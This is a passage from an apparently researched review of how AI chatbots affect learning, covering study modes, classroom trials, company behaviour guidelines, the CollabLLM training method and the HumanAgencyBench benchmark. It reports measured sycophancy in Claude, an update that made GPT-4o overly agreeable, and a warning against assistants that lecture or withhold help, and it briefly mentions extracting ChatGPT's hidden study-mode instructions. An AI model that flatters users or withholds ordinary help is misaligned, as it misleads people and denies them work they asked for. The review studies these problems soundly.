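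One experiment in the review contradicts the case for withholding answers. Cao and colleagues gave some American college students the correct answer and an explanation immediately during practice, while others had chatbots that offered encouragement and hints first. The students who got immediate answers did better.

Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the hints may explain why this differs from the Turkish result. Teachers supplied the guidance in GPT Tutor, whereas the chatbots in the American experiment wrote their own hints and eventually gave the answer. A vague hint takes time and may teach nothing. The explanation that came with the immediate answers may also have helped, as explanations seemed to help the programmers who asked an assistant to explain the code it had written.

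Other attempts to improve on a general chatbot have had similarly modest results. Fütterer and colleagues found that adding prompts about motivation and learning strategies made little difference to what pupils in German middle schools learned. Two studies of American students found no significant benefit from making them attempt a task before they could use AI, or from offering help before they asked for it. It seems that requiring more effort from students who use a chatbot does not necessarily improve their learning.

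Counting favourable studies doesn't settle the matter either. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist David Deming (2026) describes reading 75 studies, mostly randomised trials. He counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones, which made him more hopeful than he had been in January. To check whether researchers were hiding bad results, he looked at the 14 studies he could confirm had registered their plans in advance. Nine of these were positive, almost the same share as in the full set. But with only 14 studies, a rough calculation suggests the true share could be anywhere from about a third to nearly nine in ten.

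Summaries of the research may be even less reliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All of them had reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

### Study modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The large AI companies have built a version of the guided tutor into their general chatbots. This setting, called a study mode, guides a learner with hints and questions before giving solutions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offered one to ordinary users by August 2025.

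OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes the mode as offering "step by step guidance instead of quick answers". In this mode, ChatGPT asks questions, responds to what the student says and offers hints. If a student asks outright for the answer, it reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). At launch, users could turn the mode on by choosing "Study and learn" from the tools menu, as California State University, Northridge, explained to its students.

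OpenAI launched study mode as a set of written instructions for its ordinary model to encourage participation, avoid overloading the student, prompt self-reflection and give useful feedback. The programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print what appeared to be the full instructions, and the other methods he tried produced the same text (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*). OpenAI chose to use instructions because they are quick to change, and accepted that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. It said it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked.

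Google's version, Guided Learning, uses LearnLM, a family of models that the company trained specifically for teaching. Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, gives the example of a physics homework problem. Guided Learning starts to break the problem into steps, while ordinary Gemini provides the information at once. The mode launched as a switch in the prompt box (Engadget, *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students*) and was still free when Tech & Learning updated *Gemini's Guided Learning Mode From Google AI* in July 2026.

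Anthropic introduced Claude's learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to everyone that August (Dataconomy, 2025). Users select "Learning" from a menu of response styles, and Claude tries to guide them to their own solution. The University of Pittsburgh tells its students that this takes longer than getting a quick answer but often leads to deeper understanding.

If the office manager asked for the four-day-week memo in one of these modes, the chatbot would probably start by asking what the change was supposed to achieve. As with Chen and Gero's Socratic design, this would take longer than using an ordinary chatbot. The manager might welcome the questions when preparing for a difficult meeting with the director, but not when writing most memos.

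A ready-made study mode partly answers Appleton's complaint that most people wouldn't write a good prompt for a more critical chatbot. *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* says Google built one partly because people wanted help with understanding and "didn't want to have to be prompt engineers to get it". Users still have to know the mode exists and decide to use it.

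### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

The largest test of these modes comes from Google, one of the companies selling them. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Guided Learning in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. A teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classrooms had their usual lessons.

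An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Guided Learning classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, and the plausible range runs from 0.03, which is almost nothing, to 0.49.

Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion assumes pupils normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the figure reflects slow progress in poorer countries as much as the effect of Gemini.

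Stronger pupils benefited more. By a rough calculation, a pupil who started one standard deviation below the average would have gained only about 0.06. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues found earlier that people who enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most from designs that made them think.

The conversations differed greatly from those with GPT Base. Google and Fab AI classed only 5% of them, by volume, as attempts to get direct answers. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Ghahramani adds that solution-seeking questions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. (The 5% must measure something different, since it is lower than both weekly figures.) Ghahramani takes the fall as proof that the pupils wanted to understand, but they could also have asked for solutions less often because they had learned that Gemini wouldn't give them.

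The trial supports Guided Learning as part of a planned lesson. Google and Fab AI call the teachers' contributions "as essential" as Gemini's. The control classrooms had neither Gemini nor the new lesson format, and no classroom used Gemini in its ordinary mode. The gain could therefore have come from the guiding questions, the pair work or access to a knowledgeable source in schools that often lack qualified teachers.

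### When the tutor makes mistakes

A study mode protects learning only if the model follows it. *EduWild* (2026) collected 1,726 real conversations between adult learners and 217 chatbots that teachers had set up with their own instructions. It analysed 900 of these conversations and found that the chatbots failed to follow the teacher's planned steps or limits more often than they gave incorrect content. They also overloaded learners, for example by asking several questions at once.

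The researchers then added software to prevent these failures and tested it with 200 people. The average number of these failures per conversation fell by 65%, so better engineering can fix much of the problem. But the participants were playing the role of learners, and people with a real assignment due may push harder for the answer.

Wrong content still matters, because learners are often the least able to recognise it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of helping learners of science and technical subjects cope with errors in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. One chatbot gave shorter replies, and another always expressed uncertainty about its answers.

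Shorter replies didn't lead learners to consult other sources more, but they did help them notice logical fallacies. A likely reason is that a gap in an argument is easier to see in four sentences than in twenty. Shorter replies also save the reader time, which makes the change attractive.

In a study by Li and colleagues, learners accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every reply doesn't help learners identify which ones to doubt. It may just make them use the chatbot less, and those who stop using it also miss its correct explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that the warnings need to be more credible and that learners need to stay engaged even when they set the chatbot aside. Learners were not randomly assigned to chatbots, so other differences between the groups could have affected the results.

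### Leaving the mode

The main weakness of a study mode is that learners who want the answer can leave it. Claude's users can switch off the learning style at any time, and McKay notes in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* that students can easily return to direct answers. A student whose chatbot suggests working through a problem can paste the problem into a new chat and get the solution in seconds.

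Like optional friction, the mode may therefore mostly attract the people who need it least, such as those who asked for hints in the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues. If its users learned more than other students, that alone would be poor evidence that the mode had helped them.

In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Guided Learning classrooms reached the target of 12 hours of use. Their teachers had built Guided Learning into lessons, so we can't infer from this figure how many people would choose to use it. Google and Fab AI point out that voluntary use of new educational tools often stays at around 5%.

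There is some evidence that students go elsewhere for answers when they can. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of an American maths platform after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. They also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems in supervised assessments. The researchers could not see whether individual students had used a chatbot. A study mode inside the platform would not have helped students who were getting answers from ChatGPT in another tab.

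If users couldn't leave the mode, it would delay those with good reasons to want a direct answer, as other imposed friction does. For example, a student working on a physics problem may have forgotten a trigonometric formula, and a series of questions about triangles would distract from the physics.

Deming compares learners to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Like him, people can set limits before temptation arrives. For example, a student could lock a chatbot in study mode on Sunday for the whole week's homework, when the deadline is still far enough away for learning to seem worth the time. A teacher could do the same for a class. This wouldn't stop anyone from opening a different chatbot, but it might help students who would otherwise leave study mode only because it was so easy to turn off.

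Unenforced rules seem to do little for the others. Deming describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI, in which students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced a supervised final, many students dropped the course, and the average on the final was 49%. The final may have been harder, but a fall of 47 points is very large.

Teachers can also make leaving less rewarding. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths platform in American middle schools. The tutor significantly improved performance on the practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. That requirement gives pupils more reason to learn the method than if they needed only one answer, although the study found no significant overall gain on a later test. Teachers could also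 grade only the supervised exam, so that copying answers during practice would earn no marks.

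## Company rules and training goals for assistants

Liu and colleagues recommend that developers change how the ordinary chatbot behaves instead of adding a study mode. They call Socratic assistants, limits on use and similar measures "band-aids", which might help a little but leave the temptation to hand over work.

Liu and colleagues compare a good assistant to a mentor. When a student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems, the mentor eventually notices that the student is learning to rely on help instead of learning to code, and talks to them about it. The researchers think assistants don't do this because developers optimise them for short-term satisfaction. They want developers to aim to improve what people can do without AI as well as with it.

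### Interface fixes or new training goals

The "band-aid" argument that retraining would work better than an interface fix is a prediction, because the experiments with fractions and reading passages tested neither approach.

Friction is practical because designers can add it now and measure its effects. Neither the six designs by Chen and Gero nor the drafting lock by Su and colleagues required retraining a model.

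Unlike an optional mode, retraining would reach people who never open a settings menu. But it wouldn't remove the temptation Liu and colleagues describe. If one company's chatbot started withholding answers, its users could switch to a rival's.

The two approaches also overlap, because a trial of an interface can help a company decide what to train, as OpenAI planned with study mode. Appleton raises two design questions that apply to either approach. The system would have to decide when a request calls for criticism, and the designers would have to decide what happens when a user objects and asks for the agreeable version back.

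### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released the current version of its document, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026 and uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it. OpenAI last revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI had earlier explained how it measures success in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025).

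| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec and 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection" | The model can raise overlooked consequences but should leave the decision to the user |
| Learning | Matters when the person has expressed a wish to improve | The model should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
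| Engagement | Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is | Success means that people did what they came for, though OpenAI also watches return visits |
| Flattery | Claude should avoid sycophancy and be honest when the truth is unwelcome | The model should approach questions objectively and not guess that the user wants agreement |

Askell and Carlsmith give the example of acceptable reliance in which someone asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. By this standard, Claude should normally write the office manager's memo. It should respond differently if the manager has mentioned wanting to get better at writing memos, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in the manager's interest.

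Anthropic also warns against making Claude too cautious. Its list of failings includes lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, quietly giving them a watered-down version of what they wanted, and asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Askell says that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic", and that telling someone a hard truth can be a way of caring.

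Anthropic also prefers judgement to fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their emotions. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person does. The same reasoning counts against training a chatbot to make everyone write a paragraph before helping them.

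The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec discusses reflection more directly than the table shows. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and also against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond if they had information they lack or more time to think. In OpenAI's example, the model can point out that the user might regret sending an angry email, but its guess about what the user would eventually decide doesn't count as the user's decision.

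Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The angry email seems to be one of the obvious examples, since few people would object to a brief warning. It is much less clear whether a manager who asks for a memo should first have to think about it.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. By that measure, a manager's finished memo is a success whether or not the manager understands it. OpenAI also tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, and treated this as evidence of usefulness. But a manager who can no longer write a memo alone would also come back often, so we can't tell from return visits whether a tool is useful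 or has weakened its user's abilities.

In the statement, OpenAI did propose less direct help with some questions. If someone asked whether to break up with their boyfriend, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to ask questions and weigh pros and cons instead of giving an answer. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness after an update made GPT-4o overly agreeable.

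### What the companies have measured

None of this shows how the models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

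These figures come from real use, which makes them more informative than a statement of aims. But they depend on how the company's own classifier defines sycophancy, so they are not directly comparable with the endorsement rates that Cheng and colleagues measured.

The classifier rated Claude's replies, not their effect on readers. Similar figures for reliance would be harder to produce, because a classifier can detect that Claude wrote a whole memo but not whether the manager could have written one or can explain it afterwards.

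### Training on the rest of the conversation

Ordinary preference training scores a reply when it appears. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) developed a method that scores a reply by its simulated effect on the conversation that follows. They wanted to fix assistants that respond to a vague request with a complete but unsuitable answer, which the user then has to correct over several turns.

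The method works as follows:

1. The researchers start with a task that has a known goal, such as a document the user wants to produce. A second language model plays the user, who has this goal but hasn't fully explained it.
2. The assistant writes several possible replies to the user's latest message.
3. For each reply, the program simulates the next few turns of the conversation more than once, since the user could respond in different ways.
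4. It scores every simulated conversation and averages the scores for each reply. Training then makes the replies with higher averages more likely.

In simplified notation, the score for a reply is:

**M(r) = average of R(c) over the simulated conversations c that follow reply r**

**R(c) = S − min(λN, 1) + J**

- r is the reply that the program is scoring, and M(r) is its final score.
- c is one complete conversation, including the earlier messages, the reply and the simulated turns after it.
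- R(c) is the score for that conversation.
- S measures how well the result of the conversation matches the user's goal, for example by comparing the finished document with a reference version.
- N is the length of the conversation in tokens, which are words or parts of words.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty for each token. The "min" caps the total penalty at 1, however long the conversation gets.
- J is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

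Suppose the office manager wants a memo about shorter hours on full pay, but only types "Write a memo on a four-day week." The assistant could write a draft immediately and wrongly assume that staff would work the same hours in fewer days. Or it could first ask which kind of four-day week the manager means. The table uses invented scores, with λ set at 0.0005.

| Reply | Simulated continuation | S | N | Penalty | J | R |
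|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate draft | Manager notices the mistake and asks for a full rewrite | 0.8 | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Immediate draft | Manager corrects only part of the draft | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Question first | Manager answers and accepts the draft | 0.8 | 700 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Question first | Manager answers and asks for a small change | 0.9 | 900 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 1.15 |

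The immediate draft averages 0.50 and the question averages 1.20, so training would favour the question. A rater who saw only the first reply might well have preferred the draft because it looks finished.

The same formula could give a lower score to a reply that made the manager think more. Suppose the assistant asked the manager to list their own reasons before it drafted anything. The memo might match the manager's goal (S = 0.9) and the judge might like the conversation (J = 0.8), but the conversation could run to 1,500 tokens, for a penalty of 0.75. The score would be 0.95, below the 1.20 for the single question. The manager might be able to defend this memo much better in front of the director, but the formula has no term for that.

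CollabLLM rewards task success, efficiency and an engaging conversation, so it would protect a user's skill only by accident. The assistant asks questions to find out what the user wants, which can prompt some reflection, as when the manager has to choose between two kinds of four-day week. But once the assistant has the information it needs, the quickest way to a good score is to do the rest of the work itself.

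Wu and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way and called the result CollabLLM. In simulated tests, it scored 18.5% higher on task performance and 46.3% higher on interactivity than the comparison models. They then had 201 people write a document with one of three unlabelled assistants: the original model, the original model with instructions to be more proactive, or CollabLLM. People were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model and spent 10.4% less time.

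This is good evidence that an assistant can ask more questions without wasting people's time, at least if it asks the right ones. Several of the friction designs had the opposite result. But nobody in the study had to write a document alone afterwards or explain what they had written, so the results don't show whether people thought more or less. The original model was also small and is now old, and a stronger one might have inferred more of what people wanted without asking.

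A developer could add a term for skill to the formula, but it would be hard to calculate. The simulated user is a language model that can already write a memo, so it doesn't lose practice when the assistant writes one. To measure the effect on real people, the developer would have to test them without the assistant, preferably days later, and collect enough results to train on. Liu and colleagues propose a clear aim, but this kind of simulation can't provide the training signal for it.

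### Testing support for the user's agency

Tests of finished models could at least show whether new training goals have changed their behaviour. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to measure how much an assistant supports human agency, which is roughly people's ability to make their own choices and act on them. It covers six dimensions, illustrated here with the office manager.

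| Dimension | A supportive reply to the manager |
|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks which kind of four-day week the manager means |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Doesn't try to talk a manager who puts staff welfare first into caring more about costs |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false claim in the manager's request |
| Defer Important Decisions | Sets out the options and leaves the recommendation to the manager |
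| Encourage Learning | Explains how to compare sick-leave rates as well as giving the result |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Doesn't present itself as the manager's friend |

Language models wrote and checked the users' messages, and a language model also graded the replies. This makes the test easy to repeat with new assistants, but the grades measure only how well the replies fit the researchers' criteria, not whether a reply that "encourages learning" taught anyone anything.

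Sturgeon and colleagues found that the assistants they tested gave low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between companies and between dimensions of agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. More capable models were not consistently more supportive, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem. The assistants tested are now out of date, so the rankings may have changed.

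Anthropic's mixed result is a reason to be cautious about an overall score. Asking questions, teaching and respecting someone's values are different behaviours that can conflict. For example, an assistant that pressed the manager to learn about sick-leave statistics could score well for teaching while ignoring the manager's wish to spend the afternoon on something else.

*EUDAIMONIA*, the newer set of tests that counts tactics for prolonging a conversation, covers some behaviour that HumanAgencyBench leaves out. Both examine what the assistant does, so researchers would still need an unaided test, like the one Liu and colleagues used, to find out whether the user has kept a skill.

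### An adult who only wants the draft

One objection to any training goal that favours reflection is that it may interfere with users' autonomy. An adult who asks for a draft may want only the draft, and it isn't obvious that a company should decide otherwise. A manager who asks for a memo may have written fifty already and have nothing left to learn from another, or may care more about a different part of the job. Everyone leaves some thinking to other people, and choosing which parts to leave itself requires judgement.

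OpenAI makes a related argument for having its models follow user and developer instructions within set limits. If it trained them to follow only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. A company that decided which mental work people ought to do for themselves would have a similar kind of power, even if each decision were minor.

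The objection is strong against a chatbot that refuses to write the memo, but weaker against changing the default, because the existing default is also a company's choice and doesn't suit everyone. Appleton cites interviews in which 21 professional philosophers found language models of little use for critical thinking, partly because the models showed no initiative. The philosophers wanted a more demanding partner. Appleton complains that the labs have put their effort into models that think for people, and attributes this partly to economic incentives.

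One reply to the objection is that the chatbot should ask about the user's goal, for example by asking the manager, "Do you only need the text, or will you have to defend the recommendation?" The question takes a few seconds to answer, and the answer would change what a good reply is. But asking it before every email would be tiresome, and it is the kind of unnecessary check that Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid. Someone in a hurry might also say "only the text" and regret it when they have to defend the recommendation.

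The chatbot could sometimes work out the goal from context. Newsroom America reports that the new Model Spec has a section on using conversations and memories to understand people's intentions. If the manager had mentioned a meeting with the director on Thursday, the chatbot could write the memo and add that the director may ask who will answer the phones on Fridays. The manager would get the draft without delay and a reason to think about it. This respects the request better than a lock does, but the manager could easily ignore the remark or ask the chatbot to answer the director's question too.

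Another reply is that people can change a default. A chatbot could normally ask for the manager's view first and skip this step when the manager tells it to. That would preserve the manager's choice and give people who had never considered the matter some encouragement to reflect. How much encouragement they got would depend on what counts as changing the default. Mowshowitz explains that the Model Spec contains principles that users have to override explicitly and weaker guidelines that the context can override. If encouragement to reflect were a weak guideline, "write me a 300-word memo" might be enough to switch it off, and the manager would get the same reply as now. If switching it off required an explicit instruction, many people would have to type one every day.

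The standard in Anthropic's constitution is what the user would endorse on reflection, and it handles the easy cases well. The manager would almost certainly be happy to have handed over a notice about parking, but perhaps not a recommendation that affects everyone's working hours, especially if they couldn't explain it to the director. The standard also allows for differences between people, since a new manager who wants to learn the job could reasonably want the assistant to ask more questions than an experienced one would.

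It is much harder to apply during a conversation, because the manager hasn't reflected yet and the chatbot has to predict what they would conclude. OpenAI's rule that a prediction isn't a decision limits the damage from a wrong guess, since the chatbot may raise a concern but not act on it. People's later views could also be misleading. A manager who has relied on drafts for two years might endorse the arrangement because it is convenient, without noticing what they can no longer do.

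Developers could test some of these predictions with delayed ratings, like those that Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected. They could ask people a week later whether they would have preferred the draft, a question first, or a draft with objections attached. The answers would show what users endorse after time has passed, and a short unaided task could show whether they had lost anything without noticing.
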